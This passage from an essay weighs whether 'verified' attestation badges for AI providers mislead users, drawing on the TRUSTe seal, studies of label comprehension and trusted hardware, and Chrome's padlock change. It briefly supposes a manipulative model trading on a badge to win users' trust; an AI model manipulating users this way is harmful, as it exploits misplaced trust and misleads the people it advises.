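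TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures suggest that the process had some effect, but they don't show how the sites behaved afterwards. A better objection is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and that SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, while TRUSTe's seal was mainly about privacy policies. A site could bombard its users with email and still legitimately keep the seal. But visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty would still have been misled.

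An AI provider can't obtain a valid attestation by filling in a questionnaire, so the first problem would be smaller, but the second would remain because the provider chooses what to attest. A company that manipulates users through its ranking program could attest only the model and display the same "verified" badge as a company that attests everything.

### Does proof of one claim create trust in the others?

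The main objection to advertising such proofs at all is that users who see that a provider has proved the same-system claim may assume that the assistant's advice is also honest. A manipulative model would then be more effective than if the provider had not advertised the proof.

Even an accurate label can create a false belief. When the Behavioural Insights Team made a game's return to player more prominent in an experiment, the share of people who wrongly thought that 93% of players would win something rose by 11 percentage points, to 32%. Simpler wording improved understanding and made people less inclined to play, but it did not have this benefit for people with gambling problems.

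The closest study of attestation is *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026). In two surveys in 2024, 966 American adults imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device that protected their data with a trusted execution environment. In the first survey, participants correctly judged 86.5% of statements about what the hardware does, but only 71.5% of statements about its limits. Guessing would get half of them right, so the gap in knowledge was probably larger than the 15-point gap in scores.

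The second survey added answers to common questions, which helped people understand what the hardware does but made them more likely to misjudge some of its limits. Of the people who received any explanation, 80.3% said the hardware made them feel their data was at least somewhat safe, compared with 52.3% of those who received none.

That result seems to support the objection, but another is evidence against it. The explanations made little difference to how safe people felt about other things, such as who was collecting the data and why, and they barely affected people's willingness to use the technology. Participants apparently did not extend their trust in the hardware to the organisation behind it. They were thinking about privacy, though, and might react differently to a chatbot that gives friendly advice under a "verified" badge. Nobody seems to have studied that yet.

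Defenders of labels can reply that a label could include its own scope, such as "Everyone gets this model and these instructions. This does not prove that its advice is good for you." McCall and colleagues found that people did well on questions that the explanation answered directly and struggled when they had to infer the answer, so the second sentence needs to be on the label and not behind a link. It should also be short, because some people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, expected technical details to overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

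Stating a label's scope doesn't help if the label is wrong. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) studied labels that mark images as AI-generated. Some participants had not considered that the labels could be wrong, and the results strongly suggest that people lose trust in the labels after seeing errors.

When software makes the checks automatically, it may be best to show no badge. In 2023 Google replaced the padlock in Chrome's address bar because many people thought it meant that a website was trustworthy, when it meant only that the connection was secure. In Google's research two years earlier, only 11% of participants understood it correctly. An AI app could show nothing while its checks succeed, and show an explanation only when it refuses to send a message. The provider would lose some publicity, but it could still give the evidence to researchers and journalists, who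 are more likely than users to read it.
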